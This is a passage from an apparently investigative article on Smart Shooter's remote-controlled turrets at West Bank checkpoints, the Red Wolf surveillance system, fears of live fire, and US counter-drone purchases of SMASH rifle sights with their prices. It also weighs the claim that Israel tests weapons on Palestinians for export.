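The UN guidance says people should be able to identify officers who use force, for example by name tags or service numbers. Nobody in the street can see who is operating a turret, so a person it injures could learn who fired only from whatever records the army keeps. The guidance asks states to consider documenting every use of a less-lethal weapon, and says an independent authority should be told promptly of every death or injury.

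A turret's computer could log the time, operator and munition of each shot alongside the video. The log would help an injured resident only if investigators outside the chain of command could see it.

Residents have little reason for confidence in the complaints process, given its record. The Israeli rights group Yesh Din counted 2,427 complaints that soldiers had harmed Palestinians between 2016 and 2024, and prosecutors brought indictments in fewer than 1% of cases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israeli troops kill 7-month-old baby in West Bank, Palestinian officials say* (2026). That is at most 24 indictments. The figure covers all kinds of alleged wrongdoing and doesn't show how many complaints had merit. There is no public record of a complaint about a turret.

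Amnesty International reports that Red Wolf, the face-recognition system at the Hebron checkpoint, records people without their consent, draws on databases that hold only Palestinians' data, and helps determine who may pass. Soldiers have used a related phone app, Blue Wolf, since 2020 to photograph as many Palestinians as possible, and the app ranks units by the number of pictures they take. Among H2's residents, only Palestinians have to use these checkpoints, so a gun mounted over one mostly covers Palestinians. Amnesty considers Red Wolf part of a regime of apartheid, a description Israel rejects.

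So far, no published source appears to show that the turret uses Hebron's face-recognition cameras to identify and follow particular people, though the army put both at the same checkpoint. Haaretz mentioned the cameras in its article on the turret without connecting the two, and Amnesty did its fieldwork in May and June 2022, before the army installed the turret. The aiming software can track people without identifying them.

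### The fear of live ammunition

Palestinians have reason to wonder how long the army will keep its promise not to fire live rounds from the turrets. Israel already operated remote-controlled guns in Gaza and a robotic vehicle armed with machine guns along its borders.

They had also heard a similar promise before. After the army installed a remote-controlled skunk-water cannon in Bethlehem in 2014, runners in that year's Palestine Marathon said it turned to follow them as they passed, and a rumour spread that it was the same weapon as the guns on the Gaza wall. The army told +972 Magazine that the cannon could fire water and tear gas grenades but not live ammunition, then told B'Tselem that it could fire only water. At least one of these statements was wrong, since they contradict each other, though there is no report that the cannon ever fired a bullet.

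The design of the turrets offers some protection against live fire. The black sponge-tipped bullet is a 40 mm round, according to +972 Magazine's *Losing sight of the consequences of 'less-lethal' weapons*, and needs a launcher. The launcher's barrel is too wide to fire an ordinary rifle cartridge, so a soldier could not switch to live bullets by pressing a different button. However, armies also use explosive grenades of the same calibre, and no published information shows whether the turret would accept one.

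The mount offers less protection against live fire, since Smart Shooter sells the Hopper for rifles and has also shown a less-lethal version. If the turrets use a similar mount, technicians could probably replace the launcher with a rifle and load the rifle's ballistic settings. The army hasn't described any physical barrier to this. The main safeguard is a policy, which the army could change without announcing it.

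Reports from the war in Gaza make the fear more concrete. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, describes 18 children with gunshot wounds whom the physician Mimi Syed documented in Gaza in August and September 2024. Witnesses attributed 90% of the cases to small armed drones. These accounts come from a war zone and concern a different weapon, and there is no evidence that the army has armed the West Bank turrets in the same way.

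Paul Scharre worries that such systems will eventually use deadly force, and the rules under discussion in Geneva would do little to prevent this. If the army fitted a rifle to the turret and a soldier still chose each target, the weapon would be lethal but would not count as autonomous. The general law on the use of force would still apply, as it does to a soldier with a rifle.

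## Exports, US drone-defence purchases and the claim of testing on Palestinians

Foreign armies buy SMASH sights mainly to shoot down small drones. The usual defence against these drones is jamming, which drowns out the radio link between the drone and its pilot. Jamming does not work on a drone steered through an optical fibre that unreels behind it, because there is no radio link, but a bullet can bring down either kind. Scott Thompson, who runs Smart Shooter's US operations, said the sight can destroy such drones by day and by night, as Schogol reported in *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones* (2026).

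Cost is another reason. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (2026) reports that cheap, mass-produced drones are using up the US military's stock of expensive interceptors. A rifle cartridge costs far less, and soldiers already carry rifles.

A US Army spokesperson told Schogol that the sights are part of a layered defence, in which larger equipment engages drones farther away and soldiers shoot at those that get through. Those soldiers have very little time to fire. A drone flying straight at a soldier at an assumed 30 m/s would cover 100 metres in just over three seconds.

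From 250 m: 250 m ÷ 30 m/s = 8.3 s

From 100 m: 100 m ÷ 30 m/s = 3.3 s

In that time the shooter has to notice the drone, lock the sight on it and bring the barrel onto the aim point. Army Recognition's *U.S. Orders 210 SMASH 2000LE and Cerberus XL Counter-Drone Systems* is the source for the longer distance. It repeats the company's claim that SMASH sights can engage very small drones at up to 250 m. But Smart Shooter's February 2026 brochure gives only 100 m by day for the SMASH 3000, a close relative of the model the Americans are buying, so the shorter time is probably the realistic one for the American model.

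### What the trials show

US soldiers have tried the sights in several exercises. In June 2025, soldiers in Germany practised locking the SMASH 2000L onto nearby drones during Project Flytrap, an Army programme for testing counter-drone equipment, according to Army Recognition. That November, a drone operator from the 1st Cavalry Division carried one at the National Training Center in California. Neither account gives a hit rate, and a soldier who locks onto a drone still has to hit it.

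The hit rates in Army Recognition's article come from a chart in Smart Shooter's brochure, which has no results for small drones that swerve. The Israeli army's report that soldiers from one battalion shot down seven drones within seconds comes from combat, but it omits how many shots they fired and how many drones they missed. A useful trial would record the size, speed and distance of the drones, count every shot, and have the same soldiers repeat the test with an ordinary sight.

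The US Army has also experimented with anti-drone ammunition that breaks apart in flight like buckshot, which makes up for poor aim by covering a wider area, Schogol reports. In a May 2026 statement, which EDR Magazine published as *Smart Shooter receives follow-on U.S. Army award for SMASH 2000LE* (2026), Smart Shooter called SMASH the "only kinetic solution" for individual troops. "Kinetic" here means that it destroys the drone physically, which the buckshot-like ammunition would also do.

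### The American purchases

In 2020 the Pentagon put the SMASH 2000 on a short list of counter-drone systems for the armed services. This was an endorsement that obliged nobody to buy the sight. Orders came slowly at first and then much faster.

| Date | Buyer | Value | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Pentagon | none | Selection only |
| 2022 and 2023 | Army | not given | Early orders |
| May 2025 | Army | about $13 million | SMASH 2000L sights |
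| July 2025 | Marine Corps | not given | First of two recent orders |
| March 2026 | JIATF-401 | about $2.4 million | Options for another $2.3 million |
| May 2026 | Army | about $10.7 million | SMASH 2000LE sights and support |
| June 2026 | Navy | $1.8 million | First major Navy order |
| June 2026 | Marine Corps | $3.4 million | Options for another $2.4 million |
| September 2026 | JIATF-401 | up to $150 million | Framework for later orders over 36 months |

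The Pentagon set up JIATF-401, its joint task force for buying and coordinating defences against small drones, in August 2025. The task force's March order is the only one that allows an estimate of the price per sight, though some press reports gave the wrong sum. Schogol wrote that the task force had ordered just over 200 sights for $6.1 million, which would make them about $29,000 each.

The U.S. Department of War's notice *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract* puts the combined value of 210 sights and one AeroVironment Titan Cerberus XL at $6.1 million. The Cerberus, a trailer with radars, cameras and a jammer, probably accounts for more than half of that. Smart Shooter put its own base contract at about $2.4 million, including spare parts and training, in a statement carried by EDR Magazine (*Smart Shooter expands U.S. Defense activity with first JIATF-401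 order*, 2026).

If the base contract covers all 210 sights: $2,400,000 ÷ 210 = about $11,400 each

If the 210 include the optional ones: $4,700,000 ÷ 210 = about $22,400 each

The lower figure is more likely, because Smart Shooter said the options were for "additional systems". At that price the Army's $10.7 million would buy at most about 940 sights, and fewer once the support is paid for. The company says US forces already have thousands of SMASH systems, which is plausible given the size of the purchases in the table.

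The September 2026 agreement is an "indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity" contract, which fixes the terms on which the US government may order sights, training and support over three years. Those orders can total at most $150 million. Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* (2026) notes that there is no binding commitment to buy that much, so the company doesn't count the sum in its order backlog. The company's four announced US orders in the first half of 2026 totalled $18.3 million, excluding options.

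The Army and the task force announced ten contracts together, with a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion, and Smart Shooter's was the smallest. By the day of the announcement, the government had committed only $50 million to them, about 1.2% of the ceiling. The rest depends on Congress, which had extended the previous year's spending levels only until mid-December, according to DefenseScoop.

The Jerusalem Post's *Smart Shooter secures $150m. contract for SMASH 2000LE counter-drone systems* calls the company the "sole provider" under its contract. That is true of SMASH sights, which only Smart Shooter makes, but the task force can spend its money on the other nine companies' products instead. Still, Brigadier General Matt Ross, the task force's director, said that a large framework lets companies raise capital and build up stock, because they can reasonably expect more orders.

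### Other buyers

India's navy ordered a version of the sight in late 2020, and Janes reported a Dutch order in 2022. The British Army bought sights for its SA80 A3 rifles in 2023. *Smart Shooter News*, from the Israeli business-news aggregator Startupim, also mentions the sight's use on these rifles. Germany is among the company's main European customers.

The latest buyer, a European NATO member that the company hasn't named, ordered $1.1 million of SMASH 3000 SA sights in November 2026 for delivery in the second quarter of 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli company Smart Shooter wins $1.1 million NATO counter-drone contract*. At the American price, that would buy roughly a hundred sights. The contract also gives the buyer the option to order other models, including the Hopper, until the end of 2028.

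Israel's Defence Ministry has also been buying Hoppers, signing two contracts in May and June 2026 that were together worth about $4.2 million, CTech reported in *Smart Shooter Backlog Hits $51.6 Million After Surge in New Orders* (2026). Israeli customers accounted for 10% of the company's $43 million in new contracts in the first half of the year, or about $4.3 million. Nearly all of Smart Shooter's new Israeli business in that period was therefore for Hoppers, though the rifle sight still dominates its sales abroad.

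### The share listing and revenue

Smart Shooter's shares began trading on the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange on 5 March 2026, during the war with Iran. The company raised NIS 200 million (about $65 million), and existing shareholders sold another NIS 60 million of their shares, according to CTech's *Israeli defense tech firm Smart Shooter raises $65 million in IPO*. The sale valued the company at NIS 900 million. Smart Shooter had set aside $8–10 million to expand its Israeli factory and open assembly and maintenance sites in the United States, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to Globes' *Smart Shooter plans NIS 200m TASE offering*.

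Smart Shooter's sales doubled from $12.3 million in 2023 to $24.5 million in 2024, and the company expected about $36.5 million for 2025. Israeli customers placed more than half of its orders in 2023 and 2024. In the first nine months of 2025, 36% of revenue came from Israel and 40% from Europe.

Globes gives two accounts of where another 20% came from. *Smart Shooter raises NIS 200m in TASE IPO* attributes it to the rest of the world, "particularly" the Abraham Accords countries (Arab states, such as the United Arab Emirates, that established relations with Israel from 2020). Its interview with Mor two weeks later attributes the 20% to North America and the remaining few percent to other countries, chiefly those of the Accords.

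The interview's version fits the contracts better. If the 20% came from the rest of the world, North America could have provided at most the remaining 4%, or about $0.8 million of the $20.8 million in revenue. The US Army placed its $13 million order in May 2025, so even a modest delivery by the end of September would have exceeded that amount. But the company may have delivered most of those sights later, and two Globes reports use the earlier wording, so it could still be correct.

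The United States has since become the main source of new business. It accounted for 55% of new contracts in the first half of 2026, ahead of the Asia-Pacific region at 20% and Europe at 15%, according to CTech. Half-year revenue rose 27% to $16.3 million.

Globes reports that the company still lost $4.9 million in those six months. CTech's figure of a $1.5 million profit is "adjusted", meaning it leaves out some costs. Third-quarter revenue then doubled, according to Globes' *המניה הביטחונית שבעיקר ירדה מאז ההנפקה, ממריאה היום ב־30%* (2026). The $10.7 million Army order was due for delivery in that quarter and probably explains much of the rise.

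### Were Palestinians test subjects for exports?

Issa Amro charges that Israel tests weapons on Palestinians for its arms industry, and part of that charge is easy to support. The army called the Hebron turret a pilot, and people who live beneath the turrets can't opt out of a trial. Residents of al-Arroub say the turrets there fired tear gas into the camp during testing.

It is much harder to show that the trial served exports. Armies commonly test new equipment on a small scale before adopting it, so the army would probably have run a pilot even if Smart Shooter had no foreign customers. The best evidence of a link is the company's display of a less-lethal Hopper in Abu Dhabi five months after the Hebron installation. A company selling a crowd-control weapon would benefit from what soldiers had learned with a similar one. But nobody has established that the turrets were Hoppers, or that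 Smart Shooter received data from the pilot.

The sales don't fit the claim of testing on Palestinians well either. The Pentagon selected the sight and India's navy ordered it two years before the turrets went up. The company had also announced the Hopper by then. The recent American orders are for rifle sights for use against drones, which is very different from firing gas and sponge-tipped bullets at a crowd.

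Small-arms systems bring in about 90% of Smart Shooter's revenue, according to Globes. Based on the company's revenue estimate for 2025, everything else it sells, in Israel and abroad, would bring in about $3.7 million. Foreign sales of weapons like the turrets, if there were any, must have been a small part of the business that year.

This could change, because the American task force's purchasing marketplace offers the Hopper 5000 alongside the rifle sights, and the unnamed NATO member has an option to buy Hoppers. An export order for the less-lethal version would considerably strengthen Amro's case, particularly if the company cited the West Bank pilot when selling it.

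The claim of testing on Palestinians is stronger for the rifle sights, because their use in and around Gaza shaped a product that Smart Shooter exports. Mor says the work on incendiary balloons prepared the sight for use against drones, which are now the main reason foreign armies buy it. After 7 October 2023, the Defence Ministry asked the company to help analyse difficult incidents. Mor watched video the sights had recorded in combat and told Globes that the company tried to "improve what was needed, on the go". Combat therefore gave the engineers information they could use in later versions.

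The early foreign orders are consistent with this version of the charge, because they came before the turrets but after the army had begun using the sight against balloons and kites at the Gaza fence. Buyers in 2020 could already have known of that use.

Smart Shooter also uses the sight's war record to sell it. In announcing the American orders, the company called SMASH "combat-proven". Mor said its light remote-controlled systems were "fully battle tested in the last war", referring to the fighting after October 2023, not the pilot in Hebron. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to the company, its ties with foreign customers deepened after they saw how its products performed on the battlefield. This is the most direct evidence that the war helped exports, but the company has a strong incentive to tell investors that it did.

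"Test subjects" is still a poor description of most of this. The army issued the sights for combat, and there is no evidence that it used them on people to produce results for foreign buyers. Arms makers routinely study how their weapons perform in war. But the company learned from the fighting and earned more because of it. Mor herself says "it's clear that the wars have contributed to the company".

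The buyers' motives are clearer. The American officials quoted by DefenseScoop and Schogol talk about drones, supply and layered defence, and none of them mentions Gaza or the West Bank. They would naturally be interested in a sight's record against drones in Gaza, since they want it for shooting down drones, but they would learn almost nothing about how well it does this from the turrets.

A government could object to buying from Smart Shooter without accepting the claim that its products are tested on Palestinians. Who Profits, for instance, lists the company because of what the Israeli army does with its products in occupied territory. That objection would apply even if the deployment in Hebron had not helped the company win any foreign sales, and better hit rates against drones would not resolve it.
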